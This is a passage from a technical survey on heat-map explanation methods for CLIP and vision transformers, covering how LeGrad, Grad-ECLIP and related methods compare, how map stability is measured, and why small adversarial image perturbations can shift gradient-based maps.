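LeGrad applies the final text comparison to tokens from the middle of the network. This assumes that a direction that represents "dog" in the output represents roughly the same thing in layer 6. The assumption is plausible because, with residual connections, each layer adds to the tokens instead of replacing them. But CLIP's training compares the text only with the final image embedding, so earlier layers need not use the same directions.

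The averaging also matters in the last layer. In a class-token model with 196 patches, $\bar z^{\,L}$ is the mean of one class token and 196 patch outputs, and the patch outputs don't enter CLIP's match score. So $s^L$ is not the score that CLIP computes, and LeGrad's map can respond to changes in the final patch outputs that don't affect the match. Elsewhere in the paper, Bousselham and colleagues describe the class token as the image embedding. If an implementation uses the class token instead of the mean, only the class token's row has a gradient at each layer, and averaging over rows only divides that gradient by a constant.

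LeGrad needs a variant for SigLIP, which uses a pooling module to produce its image embedding. The variant passes each layer's tokens through this module to get a pooled vector, then differentiates that vector's similarity to the text embedding with respect to the module's attention weights instead of the layer's. Because the module was trained on the final layer's tokens, this variant makes an even stronger assumption about the earlier layers.

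Bousselham and colleagues noticed that in SigLIP every method they tried highlighted some background regions regardless of the text. To correct for this, they compute a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and set the original map to zero wherever the second exceeds 0.8. This cut-off is convenient for clean images but awkward for studying perturbations, because a patch whose value in the second map rises from 0.79 to 0.81 loses all its heat at once, even if its response to the original text hasn't changed.

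### How the methods are related

In one place these methods compute nearly the same thing. Take the last layer and only the class token's row. There, as the previous section showed, the derivative of the match score with respect to the attention weight $a_i$ is $w\cdot v_i$, where $w$ is the gradient at the class token's attention output. The same identity holds within each head. With a single head, the heat of patch $i$ is then

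$$H_i=\big(\lambda_i\,(w\cdot v_i)\big)^{+},$$

and the methods differ in the spatial weight $\lambda_i$. It is 1 if the map uses the gradient alone, as LeGrad does, and the attention weight $a_i$ in Chefer's method. Grad-ECLIP uses the rescaled query–key score.

In the previous section's example with four patches, the column for softmax weights therefore shows what Chefer's method would give for that row, and the column without spatial weights shows the gradient alone.

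The product $a_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$ estimates how much the score would fall if the class token received nothing from patch $i$. On CLIP the product gives poor maps, even though it seems closer than the gradient alone to what a heat map should show. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this to a few background patches that receive large attention weights and so show up in Chefer's maps. They argue that these patches respond the same way to every prompt, which makes the gradient there tiny, so a map made from the gradient alone filters them out.

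None of these maps takes into account that attention weights must sum to one. If the class token attends more to one patch, it has to attend less to the others. The derivative with respect to the query–key score $s_i$ (after division by $\sqrt d$) includes this effect:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i}=a_i\Big(w\cdot v_i-\sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot v_j)\Big).$$

A closer match between the class token's query and a patch's key raises the score only if the patch is above the weighted average. In the four-patch example, the average is about 0.79 and patch 2 has 0.5, so a closer match with patch 2 would lower the score, even though all the maps give that patch some heat.

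Outside this one row of one layer, the methods diverge further.

| | Rollout | Chefer's method | LeGrad | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score behind the gradient | none | final match score | a separate score for each layer | final match score |
| Spatial weight | attention weight | attention weight | none | rescaled query–key score |
| Clipping of negative values | not needed | in each head | in each head | after summing all channels |
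| Rows used | class token's, after multiplying layers | class token's, after multiplying layers | average of all rows | class token's |
| Layers | all | all | all | last |
| Attention heads | original | original | original | one in the last layer |

Clipping negative gradients to zero in each head before combining the heads can reverse the ranking of two patches. Suppose a model has two heads, and patch A has gradients of 0.6 and −0.5 while patch B has 0.25 in both. Clipping each head first and then averaging gives A 0.30 and B 0.25, whereas adding the heads first gives A 0.1 and B 0.5. Clipping first therefore ranks A higher, even though its gradients have opposite signs in the two heads.

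LeGrad is also close to a patch–text similarity map, even though it uses gradients. Without the feed-forward network and the normalisation, the derivative of $s^l$ with respect to an attention weight would be the dot product of the text vector and patch $j$'s value vector after projection by the head's output map. It would be the same in every row of the attention matrix. MaskCLIP computes almost the same quantity for the last layer, but it sums the heads without clipping and scales each vector to length one. In the real network, the gradient also passes through the feed-forward network and the normalisation, so the maps differ, but a good part of LeGrad's signal is still a comparison between values and text.

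LeGrad and Chefer's method both leave the encoder unchanged, so they avoid the problem that Grad-ECLIP's single-head layer causes in work on adversarial images.

### LeGrad's results on CLIP

The main evidence for LeGrad comes from 2024 tests by Bousselham and colleagues, who used a ViT-B/16 trained on two billion image–text pairs from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The segmentation test used 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects. For each image, they made a map for "A photo of a" plus the class name and counted every pixel above 0.5 as part of the object. The pixel-removal figures are average accuracies on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the correct label as the text.

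The table includes the decomposition from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, which the LeGrad paper tests under the name TextSpan. TextSpan needs no gradient. For each patch, it adds up how far the patch's contributions to the image embedding point towards the text embedding.

| Method | Overlap with object (mIoU, %) | Average precision (%) | Accuracy, least important pixels removed first (higher is better) | Accuracy, most important pixels removed first (lower is better) |
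|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 82.5 | 52.3 | 14.0 |
| TextSpan | 40.3 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 14.3 |
| Chefer's method | 47.5 | 78.3 | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| Grad-CAM, layer 8 | 44.5 | 70.3 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| Raw attention | 43.8 | 76.1 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Rollout | 40.6 | 74.5 | 44.4 | 23.0 |

LeGrad leads on overlap, by 11 points over Chefer's method and 18 over TextSpan. But overlap depends on the threshold of 0.5. On average precision, which depends only on the order of the pixels, TextSpan is just one point behind. LeGrad and TextSpan must therefore rank pixels about equally well, with LeGrad's values more often on the correct side of 0.5. Since the maps run from 0 to 1, a single very hot patch can push the rest of an object below the threshold, so a method that produces a few isolated peaks loses overlap even if it ranks pixels well.

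The same threshold probably explains part of LeGrad's larger lead on OpenImages V7, a dataset with labelled points on thousands of kinds of objects. With ViT-B/16, LeGrad reached an overlap of 48.4%, while TextSpan came second with 9.4% and raw attention got 0.9%. Scores that low suggest that few of the labelled points rose above 0.5 in the other methods' maps. Averaging Grad-CAM over the layers in the same way raised its overlap only from 8.7% to 9.5%, so using more layers doesn't alone explain LeGrad's advantage.

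LeGrad and TextSpan are about equal in the pixel-removal tests. When the least important pixels are removed first, TextSpan leads by half a point for ViT-B/16 in Bousselham and colleagues' table, although they write that LeGrad is slightly better in this test. They give no error bars, and differences this small don't show which method is better. LeGrad is much faster, processing 96 images per second, compared with 21 for Chefer's method and fewer than 4 for TextSpan.

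The Grad-CAM baseline deserves some caution because its two accuracies change from 45.3 and 22.9 to 32.0 and 36.5 when the text is the predicted label instead of the true one. The two labels are identical for every image that the model classifies correctly, so the maps for those images can't differ. The misclassified images alone seem unlikely to cause such a drop, and none of the other methods shows anything similar.

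On SigLIP, LeGrad beat Chefer's method both when the least important pixels were removed first (average accuracy of 51.7 against 49.1, where higher is better) and when the most important were removed first (17.6 against 21.2, where lower is better). That comparison doesn't include TextSpan. LeGrad's lead was smaller on a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify ImageNet, where the averages were 56.4 against 55.7 with the least important pixels removed first and 14.1 against 16.8 with the most important removed first.

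The LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP papers both find that Chefer's method beats rollout, raw attention and Grad-CAM in the pixel tests on CLIP, and that their own method beats Chefer's. Neither paper tests the other's method, and their protocols and baselines differ too much to say whether LeGrad or Grad-ECLIP is more faithful.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies rank LeGrad lower, but they test image classifiers instead of CLIP. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) ran insertion and deletion tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements for the missing pixels. For a ViT-B/16 classifier and the predicted label, LeGrad ranked seventh of ten entries, with an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.400. Grad-CAM came last with 0.212. On ViT-B/32, LeGrad ranked eighth with 0.358, just behind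 integrated gradients with 0.365.

The study's own method performed best in both cases, scoring 0.527 on ViT-B/16. It trains a network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion, then refines the map for each image in a few steps. It was expected to win because it was trained on the measure used in the test. TIS, which removes subsets of tokens and records how the output changes, is a more informative comparison because it reached 0.496 without such training. LeGrad was the fastest method, taking 0.006 seconds per image against 1.2 for TIS, so part of the gap between their scores reflects a trade-off for speed.

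Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) found in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that LeGrad's rank depends heavily on the test. When they removed pixels from least to most important, LeGrad came fourth of ten methods on ViT-B/16, with 56.4 against 68.1 for the best. On DeiT-III, another vision transformer, it came third of nine with 63.4. They then kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. With LeGrad's pixels, the target class's average probability was 26.0% on ViT-B/16 and 27.3% on DeiT-III. The leading method, which searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, got 74.2% and 76.3%, and even integrated gradients got about 50% on both.

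LeGrad seems to be good at finding the regions a classifier can do without, but poor at picking the few that would be enough on their own. The low resolution of its maps may be part of the reason. The top 10% of a map with 196 cells is about 20 patches, often in one block, whereas a pixel-level map can spread the same number of pixels over the whole object. Resolution can't be the full explanation, though, because SmoothGrad works on pixels and did worse than LeGrad. The weakness matters for attacked images because claims that attention has shifted usually rest on the brightest part of the map.

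These rankings may not carry over to CLIP. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers, including a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. The methods ranked differently across architectures, and none was best on every measure. Some gradient-based methods were much less robust on transformers with global attention, the kind that CLIP uses.

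Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, also found signs that adding gradients to attention makes maps less stable. They didn't test LeGrad, but they compared rollout with two methods related to Chefer's on a vision transformer that classifies photographs of Mexican buildings by style. SAW multiplies attention by its gradient before rollout, and Grad × Relevance, an earlier method by Chefer's group, replaces the attention weights with relevance scores. Both improved on rollout in insertion (0.861 and 0.867 against 0.848) and deletion (0.296 and 0.325 against 0.345), but scored worse on a measure of instability (3.8 and 13.5 against 2.3). The 13.5 for Grad × Relevance has a standard deviation of 10.6, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

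## Measuring how far a heat map has moved

Researchers judge a heat map's stability, including whether an attack has moved it, by measuring how much two maps differ. They use several measures, and the choice matters because the same pair of maps can be nearly identical on one and completely different on another. Below, $A$ is the map of the original image, $B$ is the map of the changed image, and $n$ is the number of patches (196 for ViT-B/16).

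### Overlap of the top patches

Top-k overlap compares only the brightest patches. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring patches in each map, the overlap is their intersection over union (IoU):

$$J=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A\cup T_B|}.$$

The number sounds harsher than it is. If the maps share a fraction $s$ of their top patches, the intersection has $sk$ patches and the union has $2k-sk$, so $J=s/(2-s)$ and

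$$s=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

An IoU of 0.44 therefore means the two maps share about 61% of their top patches, or roughly 12 out of 20. Some papers report this shared fraction instead. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), which introduced adversarial attacks on heat maps, counts the shared top pixels. So 0.44 in one paper and 0.61 in another may describe the same result.

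With $k=20$ and $n=196$ patches, two random maps share about two top patches by chance (20 × 20/196), which gives an IoU of about 0.05. This chance overlap rises with $k$, so a reported overlap means little unless the paper also gives $k$ and $n$.

Top-k overlap doesn't account for distance. A bright spot that moves to the next patch counts as lost, just like one that moves across the image. The measure also leaves out every patch ranked below the cut-off. If k is 20 and the 20th and 21st patches are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them.

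Many papers count pixels instead of patches, which can change what the overlap between two maps measures. A patch in ViT-B/16 covers 256 pixels, so the top 100 pixels of an enlarged map usually lie around a single peak. The overlap between two such sets of pixels mostly shows whether that peak stayed in place.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole map. It ranks the patches in each map by heat and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between patch $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

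$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 when two maps rank the patches in the same order, about 0 when the maps are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed. It weights every rank equally, although people who look at heat maps care mostly about the brightest patches. Suppose the 20 brightest patches swap places with the next 20 and the other 156 keep their ranks. Each of the 40 patches moves by 20 ranks, so $\rho=0.987$, while the top-20 overlap is zero. If the top 20 keep their ranks and the rest change places at random, the overlap is 1 and $\rho$ averages 0.28.

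Ties cause another problem, because Grad-ECLIP and similar methods set negative values to zero, often for many patches. The formula above isn't exact for maps with ties, and software that breaks ties by position can make two maps appear to agree on patches that have no heat in either.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, found a gap of this kind in image classifiers. They rotated images, shifted them, brightened them, added noise or compressed them, and compared the maps. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.966 for rank correlation but only 0.314 for the IoU of the top 100 values. They rescale $\rho$ to $(\rho+1)/2$, so two unrelated maps would score 0.5. Their combined scores add up only if the table contains the rescaled values, so Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.93, and the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to about 0.21.

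### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps in terms of their brightness and their pattern of variation:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar calculate the index in an 11×11-pixel window around each position and average the results.

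In dark, flat areas the constants dominate SSIM and push it towards 1. For example, two windows with means of 0.02 and 0.03 and unrelated fluctuations of variance 0.00001 have an SSIM of 0.91 with the usual constants, 0.0001 and 0.0009. A map with a few bright dots on a dark background can therefore score high even if all the dots move, because most windows contain no dots.

The constants also make papers hard to compare. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) prints them as 0.01 and 0.03, unsquared. For two windows with equal means, variances of 0.01 and no correlation, SSIM is 0.04 with the usual constants and 0.6 with the printed ones.

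### Soft overlap and earth mover's distance

Soft overlap avoids the hard cut-off at $k$. It turns each map into a probability distribution with a softmax and adds up what the two distributions share:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}},\qquad O=\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i),$$

where $q$ is the same function of $B$. The temperature $\tau$ largely determines the result. Suppose map $A$ has 20 patches at 1 and the rest at 0, and $B$ has a different 20 at 1. With $\tau=1$ the soft overlap is 0.85, although the bright regions have nothing in common. With $\tau=0.1$ it is 0.0004.

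None of the measures so far takes distance into account. Earth mover's distance does. It scales each map to a total of 1 and finds the cheapest way to rearrange the heat of one into the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\min_{f\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij},\qquad \sum_j f_{ij}=p_i,\quad \sum_i f_{ij}=q_j,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now the maps divided by their sums, $f_{ij}$ is the heat moved from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. If a spot carries all the heat and moves by one patch, the distance is 1, and if it moves by ten patches, the distance is 10.

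Faint background heat lowers the earth mover's distance. If a block of 20 patches has a heat of 1 and the other 176 have 0.1, the background holds almost half the total heat, and moving the block by seven patches gives a distance of only about 3.4. The measure also doesn't account for objects, so a long move from a dog's head to its tail gives a larger distance than a short one from its ear to the grass.

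Ghorbani and colleagues use a simpler, related measure, the distance between the two maps' centres of mass. It is never greater than the earth mover's distance (with straight-line distances), and it misses symmetrical changes, such as a central spot that splits into two equal ones to the left and right. Still, of their three measures, it agreed best with the changes people saw in the maps.

### Maximum sensitivity

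All these measures compare two given maps. Maximum sensitivity asks how far the map can move for any small change to the image. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert H(y)-H(x)\rVert,$$

where $H(x)$ is the heat map of image $x$ and $r$ the radius of the neighbourhood. A closely related measure, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use, divides the change in the map by the change in the image.

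Nobody can check every image in the neighbourhood, so Yeh and colleagues draw random samples and take the largest change, which gives a lower bound on the true maximum. An image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a few random draws are unlikely to come near the worst direction. A low score from sampling shows that the map is stable under noise, but an attack may still change it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the worst case with an optimiser. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a nearly indistinguishable image with a very different map of input gradients, although the classifier's probability for the breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few photographs.

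*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bases its stability score on the average change under random noise instead of the maximum. The average is easier to estimate, but it can hide a rare large change, which is what an attacker looks for.

Maximum sensitivity also depends on the scale of the map's values. A method whose values are ten times smaller looks ten times as stable, which is one reason to rescale maps before comparing them.

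### What rescaling hides

The usual rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 (min–max scaling) can hide a large change. Suppose four patches have heats of 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, and a perturbation cuts the heat by 90%, to 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 and 0. After rescaling, both maps are 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0, so they match perfectly on every measure above.

Flat maps have the opposite problem, because scaling exaggerates small differences. If the four patches have cosine similarities to the text of 0.200, 0.201, 0.199 and 0.200, scaling turns them into 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5. A perturbation that changes no similarity by more than 0.002 could make them 0.201, 0.199, 0.200 and 0.200, which scale to 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The bright spot moves from the second patch to the first, although the similarities hardly differed to begin with.

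A single extreme value can also change the whole scaled heat map. If the fourth patch in the first example rises from 0 to 8 and the others stay the same, the first patch's scaled value falls from 1 to 0.09. Someone comparing the two maps would conclude that the first patch now mattered much less to the model.

Top-k overlap and Spearman's correlation depend only on the order of a map's values, so scaling doesn't change them, but neither does a loss of overall strength. Dividing each map by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, also hides that loss. The simplest remedy is to publish each map's unscaled range and the match score alongside the comparison. Another is to scale both maps by the original map's minimum and maximum.

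### Why a stable map can be useless

Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that gives every patch the same value for every image has the best possible sensitivity score, because it never changes. They therefore pair sensitivity with "infidelity", which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the model's output when parts of the input change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that smoothing can make a map more stable without making it less faithful.

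A change in the heat map is not always a fault. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map may correctly describe the network at both the original and the perturbed image, in which case the network itself is fragile. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right behaviour depends on the map's purpose. A map used to find faults in a model should include whatever the model uses, even unstable background noise, whereas a map used to learn about the thing being predicted should include only features the model uses consistently. Claims of attention shift fall under the first purpose, so a map that stayed the same while the model changed would be misleading.

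Daroya and colleagues turn this into a measure called COSE (COnsistency-SEnsitivity). A good map should stay the same when the prediction stays the same, and change when the prediction changes. Consistency, $C$, is the average SSIM over pairs of maps with the same prediction. Sensitivity, $D$, is the average of 1 − SSIM over pairs with different predictions, where the change comes either from the image or from using an earlier training stage of the model. COSE is their harmonic mean:

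$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2CD}{C+D}.$$

A constant map has $C=1$ and $D=0$, so it scores zero. If an image has been flipped, shifted or rotated, Daroya and colleagues undo the change on its map before comparing. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the maps of rotated images directly, which penalises a map for rotating with the object.

Across five datasets and several kinds of image classifier, Grad-CAM had the highest COSE, 64.7%, followed by a variant of integrated gradients with 63.2%. The lowest of the seven methods scored 54.6%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method can score 50% even if its maps change by the same amount whether or not the prediction changes. If the average SSIM is $s$ in both cases, COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which reaches 50% at $s=0.5$.

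Daroya and colleagues didn't test CLIP, where the idea needs some care. If the label flips only because two texts were nearly tied, a faithful map should barely change. If the map is always for the predicted label, a flip also changes the text, and that alone may change the map. It would be better to keep the text fixed and compare the change in the map with the change in the match score. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) also combines consistency with responsiveness to changed predictions.

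Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar discard every pair in which the predicted label changes. This separates changes in the map from changes in the prediction, but it can leave few images. Their retention figures conflict. They report keeping 63.3% of ImageNet pairs, averaged over models and perturbations, but the highest rates they give for the five perturbations on any dataset average only about 41%.

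### Nine explanation methods on CLIP

The most direct comparison for CLIP is *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil. Calixto tested nine methods on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 5,285 images from RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten categories such as dog, frog and truck. No peer-reviewed version seems to exist.

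The perturbation is a single step along the sign of the gradient, with a budget of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255. It raises the match score, so the prediction should stay the same while the map changes. The thesis doesn't test attacks that lower the score, which Calixto leaves to future work.

The table gives the averages at the smallest and largest perturbations. The last column is the shared fraction of the top 100 pixels, not the IoU. M2IB learns which features it can suppress while keeping those that matter for the match. RISE covers the image with random masks and records how the score changes.

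| Method | Kind of map | Spearman | SSIM | Top-100 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | gradient-based | 0.655 → 0.615 | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.185 → 0.152 |
| CLIP Surgery | patch–text similarity | 0.636 → 0.588 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.13–0.14 → about 0.10 |
| M2IB | learned suppression of features | 0.605 → 0.538 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.13–0.14 → about 0.10 |
| MaskCLIP | patch–text similarity | intermediate | 0.54–0.61 | 0.163 → 0.123 |
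| Grad-CAM | gradient-based | intermediate | 0.54–0.61 | 0.13–0.14 → about 0.10 |
| GAME (Chefer's method) | gradient-based | intermediate | 0.54–0.61 | 0.13–0.14 → about 0.10 |
| Rollout | attention weights | intermediate | 0.731 → 0.705 | 0.186 → 0.133 |
| Self-attention | attention weights | intermediate | 0.877 → 0.868 | 0.154 → 0.119 |
| RISE | random masking | below 0.01 | about 0.386 | about 0.002 |

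Calixto concludes that Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery are the most robust, and that RISE and self-attention are considerably unstable. The measurements support only part of this. Grad-ECLIP leads on rank correlation and, at larger perturbations, on the top 100 pixels, but its SSIM is among the lowest. CLIP Surgery comes second on rank correlation and falls behind self-attention on the top pixels. Self-attention has by far the highest SSIM. Calixto suspects that its maps are static and uninformative, which would be a reason to distrust them but wouldn't make them unstable. Their sparsity may also help, since dark backgrounds raise SSIM. The conclusion that self-attention is unstable seems to rest partly on example images in which it misses the object, which is a localisation error.

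The RISE figures look like what chance would produce. If the maps have 224×224 pixels, two random sets of 100 pixels would share on average 100/50,176 of their pixels, or 0.002, which is the figure the thesis reports. The rank correlation is also close to zero. RISE may have used too few masks to produce a repeatable map, in which case two runs on the same unperturbed image would differ just as much.

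The other methods raise a similar question. Grad-ECLIP's rank correlation is already down to 0.655 at the smallest perturbation, and making the perturbation eight times larger lowers it by only another 0.04. CLIP's maps may be that sensitive to a small perturbation, but some of the initial drop could also come from a difference in how the code prepares the original and perturbed images. Running the same code with a perturbation of zero would show whether it does.

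### The comparisons a claim of attention shift needs

The first baseline for an attack is random noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 steps out of 255. For each of three heat-map methods on a small convolutional classifier, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Their attacks did considerably more damage, but reporting only the overlap after an attack would attribute to the attack changes that noise also causes. The noise didn't substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so the amount of change again depends on the measure.

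Methods that use random sampling also need repeat runs on the unchanged image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME, a method that hides random parts of an image, several times on the same input and averages Spearman's correlation over all pairs of runs. If two runs on the unchanged image correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between heat maps from before and after an attack is no evidence of a shift.

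Another baseline is how much maps of unperturbed images differ from each other. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so maps of two unrelated dog photographs may overlap well above the 0.05 expected by chance. Maps of the same clean image can also differ between encoders. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) measures this difference between standard CLIP and versions trained to resist attacks, using top-k IoU and Spearman's correlation. If a perturbation moves a map no further than a change of encoder would, the movement is weak evidence that the model has started to rely on something unusual.

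The baselines can go into a single number:

$$\text{relative shift}=\frac{J_{\text{noise}}-J_{\text{attack}}}{J_{\text{noise}}-J_{\text{unrelated}}},$$

where each $J$ is an average top-k overlap: between the original map and the map under noise, between the original map and the map under attack, and between the maps of two unrelated clean images. Zero means that the attack moved the map no more than noise did, and 1 means that the attacked map resembles the original no more than another photograph's map would. If the overlaps are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.12, the relative shift is 0.69.

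Averages can still mislead when results vary widely between images. In Calixto's thesis, self-attention maps often keep all of their top 100 pixels and often lose nearly all of them, so few images are close to the average of about 0.15. It is better to show the whole distribution, or at least the share of images whose map moved further than it does under noise.

Anyone who claims that an attack specifically targets the heat map should also compare it with an ordinary attack on the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* makes this comparison for CLIP. Its attack moved the heat to irrelevant regions without changing the prediction, a shift that standard attacks on the prediction did not reproduce.

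## Why a small change to the image can change the map

A perturbation can change a gradient-based map without changing the match score, because the map depends on the slope of the score, not its value. For example, an image with two pixels, $x$ and $y$, might have the score $S=x+20y^2$. When $y=0$, the gradient is $(1,0)$, so a gradient map gives all its heat to the first pixel. If $y$ rises to 0.05 and $x$ falls by 0.05, the score stays the same, but the gradient becomes $(1,2)$ and the second pixel gets twice the heat of the first.

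### Curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of heat maps with the approximation

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the score. The gradient can change by as much as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (ignoring its sign) times the length of $\delta$. In the two-pixel example this eigenvalue is 40, so raising $y$ by 0.05 adds $40\times0.05=2$ to the gradient.

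The score changes much less than the gradient. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient and lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the gradient changes by $\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$ but the score only by about $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. An attacker searches for such a direction, whereas random noise over 150,528 colour values typically has only about 1/388 of its length in that direction.

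A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every image and no attack can change it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw a similar difference between linear and nonlinear models with LIME and SHAP, which explain predictions without using gradients. On a toy dataset with two features, both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a two-layer network varied considerably between neighbouring points.

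Ghorbani and colleagues give the number of pixels as another cause. In the simplest non-linear model, $S=g(u\cdot x)$, a perturbation changes every entry of the gradient by the relative amount $(u\cdot\delta)\,g''/g'$. If $u$ has length one and is spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, shifting each value by 1/255 in the worst direction gives $u\cdot\delta=1.5$, so tiny changes add up. But this model can't explain why a bright spot moves, because the relative change is the same for every pixel and rescaling the map removes it. Heat can move elsewhere only if the model has at least two parts that respond to different pixels, as $x$ and $20y^2$ do above.

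The simple model is also unusual in that the same perturbation changes both its gradient and its score the most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a two-layer network, the direction that changes the gradient most can differ from the direction that changes the score most. They measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and report that they can be perpendicular.

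### The surface of constant score

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric version of the argument. All images with the same score form a surface in image space, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attack that holds the score fixed moves the image along the surface. Where the surface bends, the gradient changes direction, which changes the map.

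Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, scaled to length one. Their theorem states that for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, which measures how sharply the surface bends in its most curved direction, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the images. The theorem assumes that the activation functions are smooth, that the gradient's length is always at least some positive constant, and that the surface is in one piece near $p$. The proof follows the path in small steps. At each step, the perpendicular to the surface turns by at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the step's length, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

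In the two-pixel example, the surface is a parabola. The path along it is 0.074 long and the largest curvature is 40, so the bound is about 3.0. The actual change in $n$ is smaller, 1.05, because the curvature is largest at the starting point and decreases along the path.

The path along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the two images. Images that look the same can therefore have very different gradients even if the surface bends gently everywhere.

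Real attacks rarely keep the score exactly constant. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop that condition. They add up the Hessian's effect along any path $\gamma$ from the original image to the perturbed one and get

$$\lVert\nabla S(x)-\nabla S(x+\delta)\rVert\le H^{*}\,L(\gamma),$$

where $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path and $H^{*}$ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For a straight path, $L(\gamma)$ is just the length of $\delta$. That length is not tiny for an image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 4/255 in each of 150,528 colour values has a length of 6.1, so even moderate curvature allows a large change in the gradient.

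### Early attacks on heat maps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the maps of 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Their attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that changes the map most. It then returns the image whose map changed most among those that kept the original label. One version removes heat from the map's brightest pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass away from its original position, and a third gathers heat in a region that the attacker picks. With a budget of 8/255, the third version moved the heat in a photograph of a truck to a cloud above the truck.

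Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can copy a whole map. Their attack minimises

$$\lVert h(x')-h^{t}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x')$ is the map of the perturbed image, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight. In one example, a dog photograph received the map of a cat photograph. They attacked 100 images for each of six map methods on VGG-16, another convolutional network. No label changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. Three more convolutional networks gave comparable results.

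Both groups studied networks that use ReLU, which makes the score piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Second derivatives are therefore zero within each piece, and an optimiser that relies on them has no direction to follow. To avoid this, both groups searched on a smoothed copy of the network and tested the resulting images on the original.

### Three routes into a CLIP map

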